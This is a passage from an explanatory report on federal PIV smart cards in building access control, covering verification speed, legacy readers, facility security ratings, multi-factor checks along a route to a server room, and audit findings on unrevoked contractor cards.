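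A short limit becomes a problem during a long network failure, when the system can no longer confirm any card. Under the rule that GAO described, the system must eventually refuse everyone rather than accept out-of-date information, so the building needs another way to admit people, such as guards with a list of names.

### What makes the check slow

Reading a card's number takes less time than having its chip sign something. *FIPS 201 PIV II Card Use with Physical Access Control Systems*, a Secure Technology Alliance white paper on cards of the FIPS 201-1 period, reported that an ordinary proximity card typically unlocked a door in about one second, while a PIV card took about two seconds at best and sometimes four. In slides for an industry conference, Dulude (2014) also put public-key authentication at about four seconds.

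Newer equipment may be much faster. The trade publication Security Informed carried a claim by the manufacturer Gallagher that its system completed PIV transactions in less than 1.5 seconds. None of these numbers come from a controlled comparison of the same cards on different systems.

A few seconds per card matter at a busy entrance. If 600 employees arrive at a single turnstile, the checks alone take 10 minutes at one second per card, 20 minutes at two seconds and 40 minutes at four. The agency can add turnstiles, but each needs a reader, wiring and space in the lobby.

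The card accounts for part of the delay. It takes part in four of NIST's six steps, and its chip must test itself when it receives power, sign the challenge and send data back. Chips vary in speed, so NIST advises issuers to consider this when they buy card stock.

The type of key also affects how long the check takes. A PIV card can use either a 2048-bit RSA key or a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. With RSA, the card does more computation than the controller. The controller verifies a signature by raising a number to the public exponent, usually 65,537, which takes 16 squarings and one more multiplication. The card signs with the private exponent, which is about 2,048 bits long, so the same method takes roughly 2,000 squarings and another 1,000 multiplications. Chips use shortcuts, but signing is still much slower than verifying, and the card has to do it on the little power it draws from the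 reader's field.

With an elliptic-curve key, the card works with much smaller numbers and usually signs faster. NIST therefore suggests that issuers consider elliptic-curve keys for card authentication. Door systems must accept both kinds of key because they have to read cards from every agency.

A badly installed reader can slow down a good card. If the reader's magnetic field is weak, the chip receives too little power and runs more slowly. Interference can also make the radio exchange unreliable. Holding the card at the wrong angle or too far away has a similar effect. NIST recommends qualified installers and suggests putting a picture on the reader showing how to hold the card.

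The wiring behind the reader may also slow the check. Many door systems use Wiegand, an old standard for sending a card number from a reader to a controller. It is very slow and carries data in only one direction. With faster two-way wiring, the reader can send the card's answer to the controller and let the controller verify it. This often saves time because readers tend to have little processing power.

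Preregistration reduces the work done at the door. When Ortega registers, the station reads the card authentication certificate, validates it, challenges the card to prove it holds the matching key, and stores the certificate. At the door, the reader needs only the beginning of the CHUID to find Ortega's identifier, and the system looks up the stored certificate and its latest status. The card does not have to send the certificate, which can be much larger than the 16-byte identifier. One of GSA's test cards has a certificate of 2,160 bytes, slightly more than the recommended size. The system must also handle a card whose issuer has replaced the certificate since registration.

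The challenge cannot be moved to the registration desk in this way, because only a fresh signature shows that the real card is at the door. PKI-CAK will therefore always be slower than reading a number, as Ferraiolo and Regenscheid acknowledged. They compared the switch to PKI-CAK with the change from magnetic stripes to chips on payment cards, which also slowed transactions at first. People became more tolerant of the delay, and the equipment improved.

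### Faster alternatives

NIST also looked at payment cards for technical ideas. According to Pomcor, EMV, the specification for chip payment cards, relies mainly on symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same secret key. This is faster than a public-key signature. PIV has had a similar option, the symmetric card authentication key, but a door system can use it only if it has a copy of the secret. A bank can keep such keys for its own cards, but a federal building that admits visitors from other agencies would also have to hold and protect the keys for their cards.

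NIST therefore considers the symmetric key suitable only where the same agency issues the cards and runs the doors. The check also does not detect revoked cards, and FIPS 201-3 has deprecated it.

The optional secure messaging key is more promising. The card proves it is genuine while setting up the encrypted channel, which takes one fewer exchange than PKI-CAK. The transaction takes about 0.3 seconds, according to slides from the Secure Technology Alliance. But not every card has this key, and the check alone does not protect against a revoked card. An agency could use the key to speed up entry for its own staff, but the door would still need PKI-CAK or another universal method for everyone else.

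### Older readers that see only a number

None of this helps if a building keeps an old reader that treats a PIV card as a plain number. The card may contain a private key and a valid certificate, but the reader does not require a signature, so an attacker's copy needs only the right number to pass as Ortega's card. If the reader also discards the rest of the CHUID, the system loses the issuer's signature and the expiration date. It then cannot detect an invented number or an expired card unless its own database shows the problem.

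Dulude counted this kind of reading as zero authentication factors and put it in the same category as an uncontrolled area. That fairly describes the door's electronic security, even though employees see a modern government card and hear the reader beep.

Old systems often shorten the number as well. A common format has 26 bits: 8 for the site, 16 for the card and 2 for detecting transmission errors. That allows 256 sites and 65,536 cards per site, but PIV's six-digit credential number alone has a million possible values. Suppose an installer makes Ortega's number fit by keeping only its last 16 bits. The credential number 123456 then becomes 57920 (123,456 − 65,536), and a colleague whose credential number is 57920 will look identical to Ortega at that door.

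To prevent such collisions, GSA's *Functional Requirements and Test Cases* requires products to process, send and store 128-bit credential numbers. That is 16 bytes, more than the 10 to 15 bytes that NIST says a typical installed reader can send to its controller. An agency may therefore have to change the connection between reader and controller, and perhaps the cable, before its readers can send a full identifier.

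Because Wiegand wiring is one-way, the controller inside the protected area cannot send a challenge to the card. The reader on the outside wall must either do the cryptography or skip it, then send the controller a number. NIST warns that attackers can easily mount technical attacks on equipment at the outermost perimeter and says this equipment needs special protection.

Some older systems can accept PIV cards after a software update, and many recently installed ones already have suitable cables. NIST also describes a dedicated authentication controller, which handles the challenges with stored certificates and then passes the card's identifier to the existing control panel. This lets an agency keep more of its old equipment if the panel can store the whole identifier. The Secure Technology Alliance points out that other systems cannot support PIV cards, and the agency will have to replace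 them.

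## How a facility combines checks across security areas

A tap that proves a card is genuine may be enough at the edge of a site, but an agency will want more evidence before it lets someone near its servers. Suppose Ortega's agency is planning a separate building for its computers. The grounds are fenced, with a single gate, 120 people will work on an office floor, and staff can reach the server room only through the offices. The agency has to decide what to require of its staff, including a system administrator named Haddad, at the gate, the office floor, and the server room.

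### Rating the building

The agency first rates the risk to the building as a whole. Non-military federal facilities follow the Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024), a standard with five steps: rate the building, assess its risks, choose a strategy, carry it out and measure the results. Executive Order 14111 requires the committee to monitor whether agencies comply, and the Interagency Security Committee (2024) has published benchmarks for that purpose.

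The rating is the Facility Security Level (FSL), which runs from I for the lowest risk to V for the highest. It depends on five factors, each worth one to four points. The server building might score like this:

| Factor | The server building | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mission criticality | Headquarters would run from these servers in an emergency | 3 |
| Symbolism | The agency's seal is on the gate | 2 |
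| Population | 120 people, including the average number of visitors | 2 |
| Size | 60,000 square feet | 2 |
| Threat to tenants | Almost no public contact, very little crime nearby, no history of protests or violence | 1 |
| Total | | 10 |

A total of 5 to 7 points gives FSL I, 8 to 12 gives FSL II, 13 to 17 gives FSL III, and 18 to 20 gives FSL IV. The server building therefore starts at FSL II. The agency may raise or lower the rating by one level to account for something the five factors miss, as long as it records the reason. It chooses FSL III because other agencies' systems depend on these servers and an outage would spread to them. The agency must address any particular threat in the risk assessment rather than by raising the level.

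No point total leads to FSL V, but an agency can choose that level for a facility that scores high on mission criticality or symbolism and is the only one of its kind, or nearly so. The Interagency Security Committee cites a laboratory that does critical research on disease agents as an example. Such a laboratory could be rated far too low on points alone, because a score of 4 for criticality and 1 for each of the other factors adds up to 8, which is FSL II.

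The agency, as the only tenant, makes the final decision on the rating after consulting the building's owner and the organization responsible for its security. In a building with several federal tenants, a committee of the tenants decides.

An FSL III facility has a "medium" baseline level of protection, which planners use while they design the building or negotiate a lease. The baseline applies only until the security organization has assessed the facility's risks. For each event on a standard list, the organization considers the threat, the building's vulnerability and the consequences. It may find that the facility needs more protection than the baseline against one event and less against another. If the agency cannot provide that protection, or its headquarters refuses to fund it, the agency must document the risk it is accepting. The security organization repeats the assessment every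 three years at FSL III and every five years at FSL I and II.

The public cannot see which protective measures the Interagency Security Committee expects at each level, such as those for a door in an FSL III building. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's web page *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers* lists the appendix of countermeasures as For Official Use Only.

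### From the building's rating to its doors

NIST advises against deriving the check at a door directly from the FSL, because the FSL describes a whole facility, and doors within a facility protect different things. A low-risk campus may contain one very valuable asset, while an FSL V facility may have a visitor center that anyone can enter. The scoring also gives a building's size and population as much weight as its mission. An office with 800 people, 300,000 square feet and 2 points on each of the other factors would score 14, which is FSL III, the same level as the server building, even if it held nothing valuable.

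If the agency applied the same check everywhere, it would have to either require a PIN and a fingerprint from all 120 people at the gate or let anyone who found a card reach the servers by tapping it.

The FSL still affects the plan. NIST expects facilities at FSL III and above to have a PACS, whereas those at FSL I or II may decide against one. NIST's *FIPS PUB 201-3* also requires agencies to follow the policies for their facility's security level when they choose how much assurance a check must provide. The agency therefore uses the FSL to judge the general risk and then assigns each part of the site to one of three kinds of area:

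| Area | Who can usually enter | Impact if protection fails | Minimum factors | In the server building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Anyone affiliated with the agency | Low | 1 | Grounds inside the gate |
| Limited | Members of a particular group or role | Moderate | 2 | Office floor |
| Exclusion | Only people with individual authorization | High | 3 | Server room |

Everything outside the gate is unrestricted. Agencies may use other names for these areas, provided their rules are consistent with NIST's.

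If losing the servers would do serious harm, the server room should be an Exclusion area, even on an FSL III campus. NIST's sample FSL III campus has only Controlled and Limited areas, and Exclusion areas first appear in its sample for FSL IV and V. NIST describes these samples as examples, and it grades by area because a valuable room can be inside a modestly rated site. A planner who treated the samples as rules would require only two authentication factors for the server room.

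### What each check proves

The agency can choose from several checks besides PKI-CAK. The table shows how many factors each counts for. The virtual contact interface is the encrypted radio channel that some cards support.

| Check | What success proves | Interface | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKI-CAK | The card is genuine | Contacts or radio | 1 (have) |
| SM-AUTH | The card is genuine | Contacts or radio, on cards that support it | 1 (have) |
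| SYM-CAK (deprecated) | The card holds a secret that the door also holds | Contacts or radio, on cards that support it | 1 (have) |
| BIO | The person matches a biometric record that the issuer signed | Contacts or virtual contact interface | 1 (are) |
| BIO-A | The same, with an attendant watching | Contacts or virtual contact interface | 2 (have, are) |
| OCC-AUTH | The card is genuine and the person's finger matches a template inside it | Contacts or radio, on cards that support it | 2 (have, are) |
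| PKI-AUTH with PIN | The card is genuine and the person knows its PIN | Contacts or virtual contact interface | 2 (have, know) |
| Visual check (deprecated) | The card looks genuine and the person resembles the photograph | A guard | Too weak for any area |

PKI-AUTH is a challenge-response check like PKI-CAK, but it uses the PIV authentication key, which Haddad must unlock by entering a PIN on the reader's built-in keypad. A valid signature therefore proves that the card is present and that the person using it knows the PIN. If a fingerprint comparison inside the chip unlocks the key instead, the two factors are the card and the fingerprint.

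OCC-AUTH also compares the fingerprint inside the chip. The reader sends the new fingerprint template to the card over an encrypted channel, and the card returns a yes-or-no result with a code showing it came from that card. This provides two authentication factors wirelessly, without a PIN. The card must block the method after a set number of failures. ID Tech Wire's *NIST Updates PIV Standard Seeking FIPS 201 Alignment* reported that a revised companion document caps that number at 10.

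SM-AUTH authenticates the card by setting up the encrypted channel, and involves no other step. NIST added the method in 2022, four years after publishing its facility guidelines, so the guidelines don't list how many factors it provides. It would naturally count as one factor, because it proves the same thing as PKI-CAK.

OCC-AUTH and SM-AUTH both depend on optional features that a card from another agency may lack, so NIST advises against relying on them alone at any door. The virtual contact interface is also optional, so a door that uses PKI-AUTH or BIO should have a contact reader.

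The visual check is weak because scanners and card printers make convincing fakes easy to produce, agencies put different security features on their cards, and guards often give a card only a glance. NIST says agencies should not use it on its own and expects to remove it from the standard.

Of these methods, only PKI-CAK and PKI-AUTH detect a revoked card by themselves. With the others, the door system must separately check the status of one of the card's certificates.

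### Why BIO counts as one factor

At a BIO door, Haddad inserts a card, types a PIN and puts a finger on a sensor. That looks like three factors, but NIST counts one. The reason lies in the steps:

1. The system reads the CHUID or a certificate from the card, verifies its signature and checks the expiration date.
2. Haddad enters the PIN, and the card checks it.
3. The system reads the biometric record from the card and verifies the issuer's signature on it.
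4. The sensor takes a new sample, and the system compares it with the record.
5. The system confirms that the record and the data from step 1 contain the same identifier, then looks up that identifier in the access control list.

The system never sends the card a challenge, so it does not verify that the card is genuine. Suppose Haddad resigns and, before returning his card, uses his PIN to read his signed fingerprint record. He copies the record and the CHUID to a programmable chip, which he sets to accept any PIN. At the BIO door, the signatures are valid, the expiration date has not passed, and his fingerprint matches. The check correctly identifies Haddad, but the PIN entry verifies nothing, and the system does not detect that he no longer has a PIV card. Only a separate revocation check or an up-to-date access list would keep him out.

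BIO-A adds an attendant who watches Haddad use the card and give the sample. The attendant can notice a fake finger or someone tampering with the reader's wiring. NIST also judges that the attendant makes a fake card less likely to succeed, so it counts the card as a second factor. This seems generous, because NIST gives little or no weight to a guard's inspection of a card when that is the only check. A well-printed copy could fool the attendant, just as it could a guard at the gate. The PIN still doesn't count as a factor, because the system has not authenticated the card that checked it.

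Combining PKI-CAK with BIO at the same reader solves the problem and yields three factors. Haddad's homemade chip would fail the PKI-CAK challenge because it lacks the private key. A card that passes is genuine, and a genuine card releases the fingerprint record only after checking the PIN, so the PIN counts as a factor too.

NIST recommends that biometric readers, especially at Limited and Exclusion areas, be proven to reject artificial fingers. An unattended reader in an unrestricted area should have a hardened case to keep attackers away from its electronics.

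### Haddad's route to the servers

NIST does not require three factors at the server room door itself. It lets a door count factors that the person has already proved on the way in, which it calls authentication in context. The agency could therefore plan the route like this:

1. At the gate, Haddad taps the card for PKI-CAK. This proves something he has, and one factor is enough for a Controlled area.
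2. At the office floor he uses BIO. This adds something he is, for a total of two, which is enough for a Limited area.
3. At the server room he uses PKI-AUTH with a PIN. This proves possession of the card again and adds something he knows, for a total of three.

Haddad has not yet reached three factors at the office floor, even though he used a genuine card at the gate and typed a PIN at the second door. The office door did not authenticate the card that accepted the PIN, so he could have tapped his real card at the gate and inserted a fake one upstairs. NIST's list of permitted combinations therefore requires the server room to check the PIN after this sequence.

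Replacing BIO with PKI-AUTH on the office floor would leave Haddad one factor short. PKI-CAK proves possession of the card, and PKI-AUTH proves possession of the same card plus knowledge of its PIN. Written as sets, the total is:

{have} ∪ {have, know} = {have, know}

Haddad's card and PIN are two factors, and using them again at another check doesn't add a third. The two methods use different keys, but both keys are in the same chip, so anyone with his card and PIN can pass both checks. Only a biometric can supply the third factor.

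The order matters too. NIST recommends that the check at an Exclusion area provide at least two factors at that door, whatever the person has proved before. The table applies these rules to several plans for the server building:

| Gate | Office floor | Server room | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKI-CAK | BIO | PKI-AUTH with PIN | Acceptable |
| PKI-CAK | PKI-AUTH with PIN | PKI-AUTH with PIN | Only two factors in total |
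| PKI-CAK | PKI-AUTH with PIN | BIO | Three factors in total, but only one at the server room |
| PKI-CAK | PKI-AUTH with PIN | BIO-A | Acceptable |
| BIO | BIO | PKI-AUTH with PIN | Only one factor at the office floor |

If the builders added a freight door from the grounds straight into the server room, someone using it would bypass the office floor and would have proved only possession of a card, at the gate. Under NIST's combinations, the freight door would therefore need all three factors, for example PKI-CAK and BIO together. A locked cage inside the server room would be another Exclusion area, and NIST recommends two or three factors at its door even though Haddad has just proved three.

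NIST suggests that agencies consider checking revocation status online at Exclusion areas instead of relying on stored results. Fewer people enter a server room than pass through the facility's gate, so a short delay at the server room matters less.

### When an inner door can rely on an outer one

Authentication in context works only if the areas are nested, so that nobody can reach the inner door without passing the outer one. The outer check must also have succeeded. If the system could not validate the cardholder's certificate at the gate, that attempt does not count toward the authentication required at an inner door.

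The agency also has to deal with tailgating and piggybacking, in which someone follows an authorized person through an open door, with or without that person's help. NIST describes two ways to do this. A turnstile or similar barrier can limit each successful check to one person, or the PACS can record entries and open the inner door only to someone who recently authenticated at the outer one. NIST considers an entry recent if it is reasonable to believe that the person has not left the area since.

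At a vehicle gate, for example, Haddad might drive in with a colleague and be the only one to tap a card. The colleague would then reach the office floor without having authenticated, and BIO would provide only one of the two factors required in a Limited area. A PACS that records entries would deny the colleague access until they went back and tapped. A pedestrian turnstile would have prevented the colleague from getting in this way.

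A system that records entries but not exits can make the opposite mistake. Suppose Haddad goes home at noon and leaves his card in his desk. At 12:30 the system may still list him as on the office floor. NIST notes that rigorous authentication in context historically needed exit tracking and person-traps, small chambers that let one person through at a time, but it still considers partial versions valuable.

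Even if the facility prevents all tailgating, someone else could use Haddad's card to enter the server room. Suppose a colleague with legitimate access to the office floor watches Haddad type his PIN at the BIO reader and later takes the card from his desk. At the server room, the colleague inserts the card and enters the PIN. The PACS has a record that Haddad gave a fingerprint that morning and is still inside, so it counts three factors and opens the door without ever comparing the colleague's fingerprint with Haddad's record.

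Three factors checked across several doors are therefore weaker than three checked at one door. For a room this valuable, the agency would do better to compare fingerprints at the server room itself. It could use PKI-AUTH at the office floor and BIO-A at the server room, though that means paying an attendant. It could instead combine PKI-CAK with BIO at the server room, which needs no attendant and does not depend on the checks at the outer doors.

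If the site were shared and a second federal agency ran the gate, Haddad's agency could count the gate check only if the two door systems exchanged data. If a private landlord ran the gate with ordinary badges, Haddad's agency could not count that check and would have to require two factors at the office floor.

### Confidence ratings and the age of the guidelines

NIST also rates how much confidence each check gives in a person's identity. The facility guidelines use the scale from the 2013 standard, FIPS 201-2, but the 2022 standard changed the labels:

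| Check | Rating in 2013, used in the guidelines | Rating in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual check | Little or no | Little or no |
| PKI-CAK, SYM-CAK | Some | Some |
| SM-AUTH | Not included | Some |
| BIO | High | Medium |
| BIO-A, OCC-AUTH, PKI-AUTH | Very high | High |

This makes the two documents hard to use together. The guidelines call for "high" or "very high" confidence in a Limited area, but BIO is now only "medium", so a literal reader would remove it from Haddad's office floor. They also call for "very high" confidence at a high-risk campus's Exclusion areas, but that rating no longer exists.

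NIST probably renamed the top two levels and did not intend to ban BIO from Limited areas. The checks are still in the same order, and the 2022 standard refers agencies to the guidelines for how many factors each area requires. Planners can avoid confusion by following the factor counts and permitted combinations instead of the labels.

A new edition of the guidelines would resolve the mismatch, but NIST has not published one. NIST announced the current edition, SP 800-116 Revision 1, in *Best Practice Guidelines for Using PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (2018), which explains that the revision follows FIPS 201-2. NIST's PIV project page, last updated in December 2025, still lists FIPS 201-3 as the current standard, so the guidelines remain one version behind.

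The guidelines are also out of date in describing BIO as a comparison of fingerprints or irises, because the current standard and its companion documents allow facial images too. Facial comparison could help a colleague of Haddad's who has no usable fingerprints. NIST recommends substituting PKI-AUTH for BIO, so the colleague would use PKI-CAK at the gate and PKI-AUTH at both inner doors. Those checks provide only two factors, and the server room requires three. Every card must contain a facial image, so a camera at the office floor could supply the third factor.

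### What the guidelines leave out

A plan that satisfies all these rules covers only authentication. It does not settle who belongs on the server room's access list, detect an intruder who climbs the fence or make the door strong enough to resist force. NIST also leaves these matters out of the guidelines:

- **Exit and tracking.** Authentication in context depends on whether Haddad is still inside, but the guidelines do not explain how to monitor people leaving or moving between doors.
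- **The design of the PACS.** NIST does not evaluate particular designs or set a standard for them. It does say that agencies must protect the servers, databases, workstations and network equipment of a PACS like those of any other IT system. An attacker who can edit the access control list may be able to add a card of their own.
- **Fire and evacuation.** NIST does not cover connections between the PACS and fire, evacuation or surveillance systems. If following the guidelines would endanger people's lives, the agency must deal with that danger first.

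The guidelines also say little about people without PIV cards. Agencies do not have to issue them to people employed for six months or less, and an employee who forgets a card may get a temporary badge for the day. Such badges must be distinguishable from PIV cards by eye and electronically. NIST recommends smart cards that work with the same readers, but does not say whether someone with a temporary badge should be allowed into an Exclusion area or what escort they would need. The guidelines do not automatically apply to national security systems, and rooms for classified work have their own rules.

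## What auditors found in federal buildings

The plan for Haddad's server building works only if every door checks cards as designed and somebody cancels his access when he leaves. GAO has examined how well agencies manage this, as have the inspectors general of large agencies, who work inside an agency but independently of its managers. Most of the failures they found were in door systems or card management. They reported no case of anyone breaking a PIV card's cryptography, but they did not set out to test it.

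### Agencies issued cards faster than they used them

OMB told agencies to give PIV cards to everyone with up to 15 years' service by October 2007, and to all other staff a year later. For GAO's *Personal ID Verification* (2011), auditors examined the progress of eight agencies, including the Department of Agriculture and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They studied plans and quarterly status reports and interviewed officials. Some of the figures were the agencies' best estimates.

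GAO found that agencies had made substantial progress in investigating staff and issuing cards, but only fair progress in using the cards' electronic functions to control entry to buildings. They had made limited progress in using the cards for computer log-in and minimal progress in accepting other agencies' cards. An agency could therefore issue chip cards to most of its staff while guards at many of its entrances still checked only the photograph.

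Several agencies had not made new door systems a priority, and officials also blamed a lack of money. Some agencies could not effectively track contractors' cards or revoke them when a contract ended, and inspectors general kept finding this problem over the next decade. GAO recommended that the Department of Agriculture determine which of its less common categories of staff needed cards, but the department did not act until July 2015, almost four years later.

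### Five agencies in 2018

In a 2018 audit that focused on door equipment, GAO asked officials at five selected civilian agencies, most of them with large numbers of buildings, what approved equipment they had bought since 2013, when GSA began testing products more strictly. GAO also interviewed seven manufacturers and five integrators, the contractors that install door equipment and connect it to an agency's network. It warned that its findings could not be generalized to other agencies.

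| Agency | Facilities | Progress by late 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | About 340 buildings, excluding courthouses | 70 met the requirements and another 90 partly met them |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 72 | None met the latest requirements |
| Bureau of Prisons | Three headquarters buildings, six regional offices and the prisons | Approved equipment in the offices, none in the prisons |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | 625 | 139 upgraded, but none of those fully compliant |
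| Coast Guard | 1,400 | None fully compliant, with work under way at four locations |

The Environmental Protection Agency's buildings all met an earlier edition of FIPS 201, but not the newer requirements for authenticating visitors' cards from other agencies. TSA officials said their 139 upgraded facilities lacked only a similar capability. This gap was serious because without that capability, facilities could not detect a revoked card from another agency.

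Prison officials questioned whether automatic doors suited their buildings. They wanted staff to manually check that nobody was entering by fraud or acting under duress. GAO did not decide whether the requirements should apply to prisons.

Officials at most of the agencies complained about cost. TSA planned to spend about $73 million over five years, or roughly $117,000 per facility, and received no extra money for it. OMB staff replied that agencies had already had 13 years to replace their equipment, and that poor planning and training might be the real problem. An agency could have spread much of the cost over those 13 years by buying compliant equipment whenever old systems wore out, but it would still have had to pay for it from its ordinary budget.

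Old equipment raised the cost further. Some of the people GAO interviewed said that connecting new parts to an existing system was often harder and more expensive than starting again. Officials at two agencies said colleagues were reluctant to network their door systems for fear of attacks. Other officials called this fear unfounded. That seems too dismissive, although offline systems receive updates about revoked cards late.

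Agencies were also unsure how to buy the equipment. GSA offered door systems through two sets of government-wide contracts, Schedule 70 for information technology and Schedule 84 for physical security equipment. According to OMB staff, Schedule 84 did not have the same testing requirements, so a company could use it to avoid the tests its competitors had paid for. OMB wanted agencies to use only Schedule 70, while GSA said either was acceptable.

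### The 10 percent estimate

Neither OMB nor GSA collected data on how many federal buildings complied. Lori Rectanus, who directed the GAO audit, said in *Accessing Federal Facilities*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, that some private companies had estimated that less than 10 percent of federal systems complied, but that no data supported or refuted this.

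The companies knew the market, but they also stood to gain from selling upgrades. GAO's figures allow a rough comparison. Adding up the four agencies with usable counts gives:

70 ÷ (340 + 72 + 625 + 1,400) = 70 ÷ 2,437, or about 3%.

Without the Coast Guard, which accounts for more than half of those facilities, the share is about 7%. For GSA alone, it is 21%. Some of the facilities may not need a door system, depending on their risk assessments. The counts suggest that full compliance was uncommon in 2018, but they cannot confirm the industry estimate.

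GAO recommended that OMB establish a baseline and monitor progress. In May 2026, GAO still listed this recommendation as open and was waiting for information from OMB, so the government apparently has no official adoption figure. GAO's other recommendation concerned the obstacles agencies faced. GAO closed it after the Interagency Security Committee published a guide to facility access control in 2020. The guide may help agencies comply, but it does not measure how many have done so.

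Rectanus told ASIS International that GAO had found no specific case of unauthorized entry caused by noncompliant systems, but she warned that many facilities might not know if one had occurred. This limits the evidence, because an access system that cannot distinguish a copied card from a genuine one will log the copy as an ordinary entry.

### What GSA's approval covers

At first, manufacturers arranged their own tests for GSA's Approved Products List, and the tests covered each product separately. Agencies then found that some approved products did not work together. In 2013 GSA began to require end-to-end testing, in which a laboratory tests the equipment as part of a complete door system. This program includes the tests with deliberately faulty cards. Officials and companies told GAO that the new tests had greatly reduced problems with how products worked. GSA also evaluates integrators,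 and had 25 on its list in November 2018.

The laboratory tests a particular configuration, but the agency may install a different one. Suppose Ortega's agency buys an approved reader but connects it to an old control panel that accepts only a card number. The system may then open the door without challenging the card. Or suppose the agency buys a complete approved system, but its network staff block the connection to the card issuer. The system then cannot check for newly revoked cards, even though every part is on the approved list.

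A Department of Homeland Security official told GAO that most agencies were adding to existing systems, which required special configuration and approval from their IT staff. Buying an approved system therefore did not ensure compliance with FIPS 201. Manufacturers and integrators also said that contracting officers often did not understand the requirements and might hire under-qualified installers. GSA offers standard contract wording but cannot require agencies to use it.

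According to Rectanus, industry leaders were also concerned about companies that called themselves compliant without having completed GSA's tests. An agency can check GSA's list of approved products before it buys, but it can only find out whether a finished door works by testing it, for example with a revoked card.

### Building badges outside the PIV system

Some people could enter GSA buildings with a local badge instead of a PIV card. For *GSA Facilities at Risk* (2016), GSA's Office of Inspector General surveyed all 11 of the agency's regions and inspected 14 facilities in four of them. The inspectors found 17 designs of local badge in use. GSA managed 8,603 buildings at the time and did not track how many of these badges were in circulation.

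At one FSL III facility, staff had made a badge by pasting a contractor's photograph into a word-processing document, printing it on copy paper and laminating it. At an FSL IV facility, a barber who rented space in the building came in with a badge from an agency that had moved out. GSA had no background investigation on file for him. In the same building, badges opened unstaffed doors electronically, and 116 former contractor employees still had active badge access.

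The inspectors also compared a sample of badge records with the results of background investigations. Seven people with active badges had failed their investigations, and more than 170 others were no longer listed as active contractor employees.

GSA's policy allowed local badges for limited groups, such as visitors and temporary workers. Three regions also gave them to some long-term contractors who did not use GSA's computers. Two regional officials said this saved money and reduced the risk of losing track of PIV cards when contractors left. But anyone holding an uncollected local badge could be just as hard to keep out, and some of these badges had no expiration date.

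GSA could not always stop tenants from using local badges instead of PIV cards. In a shared building, a tenants' committee chooses the security measures, and larger tenants have more votes. GSA manages the building but could not overrule the committee. According to GSA staff, committees allowed local badges because PIV cards were expensive and old door systems could not read them.

### Contractors' cards that GSA lost track of

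A companion GSA OIG report of the same date, also titled *GSA Facilities at Risk* (2016), dealt with contractors' PIV cards. Ten of GSA's 11 regions said the responsible officials did not consistently collect cards from people who left. Some officials said they were too busy or had not known it was their job. At one FSL IV building, inspectors saw seven contractor employees get in with cards that had expired six to nine months earlier.

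GSA's database was too unreliable to show how widespread the problem was. It listed more than 92,000 active contractor employees, although officials thought the true number was about 50,000. It also left out the results for 638 people who had failed background investigations, nine of whom had received PIV cards.

GSA OIG's *GSA's Mismanagement of Contract Employee Access Cards* (2020) examined the problem again, using the records of 39,090 contractor cards that GSA had activated between February 2017 and August 2019. GSA could not account for 14,928 of them, or 38%. The database listed 10,820 of the missing cards as electronically active, but the auditors later confirmed that GSA had already deactivated 450 of these. In July 2020, GSA still could not account for 12,814 cards.

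Most of the missing cards belonged to people whose contracts had expired. Some of these people may have moved to another GSA contract without anyone updating the record, so they may still have been entitled to their cards. About a third of all contractor records had missing or incorrect information in at least one important field.

The auditors also found that GSA had not collected the cards of 264 people who had failed their background investigations. It had deactivated 29 of these cards, but the database still showed them as active.

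GSA had no formal procedure for recovering cards, and the officials responsible for collecting them had devised their own methods. One kept a spreadsheet and could not account for 17% of the cards assigned to her. Another waited for contractors or headquarters to tell him which cards to collect, and could not account for 67% of his. Two officials are too few to prove that the spreadsheet caused the difference.

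In March 2025, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* concluded that GSA had taken appropriate corrective action and needed to do nothing more. The reviewers examined documents and interviewed officials but did not publish a new count of missing cards, so it is unknown how much card recovery improved.

### What a former employee's card can open

Collecting a card, revoking its certificates and removing its holder from the access control list are separate tasks. Whether failing at one of them lets someone in depends on the door. Suppose Tran keeps her PIV card after her contract ends:

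| What the agency has done | Guard looks at the card | Reader takes only its number | Door uses PKI-CAK and checks revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | May admit her | Opens | Opens |
| Revoked the certificates | May admit her | Opens | Refuses |
| Removed her from the access control list | May admit her | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both of the above | May admit her | Refuses | Refuses |

The table covers the case where her card has not expired, the guard does not consult an up-to-date list, and each door has received the latest data.

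In the first row, management fails, while the card and even the best door work correctly. In the second, management has done part of its job by revoking the card, but a weak door does not check for revocation. This is why GSA OIG still worried about deactivated cards that GSA had not recovered, since someone could use one to enter a building that relied on visual checks.

### Departed staff at Homeland Security and elsewhere

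DHS OIG (2018) found that DHS issued PIV cards effectively but did not give enough priority to terminating the cards of contractors who had left. Auditors had already reported many of the same problems in 2007 and 2010.

A later audit, DHS OIG's *DHS Did Not Always Promptly Revoke PIV Card Access*, covered 137,375 employees and contractors who left the department between fiscal years 2018 and 2021, according to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*. The department revoked 51% of their PIV cards within the required 18 hours and 22% late. It may never have revoked the other 27%, about 37,000 cards.

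The uncertainty about those 37,000 came partly from poor records. The Intercept (2022) reported that some officials deliberately left out revocation dates because entering them made reports too large and slowed the database. Some of the cards without a date may therefore have been revoked, but the auditors could not tell which. The DHS OIG page on the federal oversight website lists all six of their recommendations as open.

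Auditors reviewed about 2,700 Energy Department departures and found that staff had not updated the card database in 39% of cases, FEDweek reported. Of the cards with no record of destruction, 66% had not been retrieved and destroyed, so about a third of those cases were only record-keeping failures. The proportion at DHS could be quite different.

Collecting a departing employee's card on time does not guarantee that anyone updates the door system. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that most managers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) properly collected the cards. But for 79% of a random sample of former employees, security staff had not removed building access within the required 18 hours, even when managers had processed the paperwork on time.

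Long delays in collecting or deactivating cards affect relatively few of them, but those cards remain usable in the meantime. Officials collected 77 contractor cards between 1 and 646 days late and took up to 598 days to deactivate some of them, according to HSToday's *OIG Finds Access Security Weaknesses at the Department of Transportation*.

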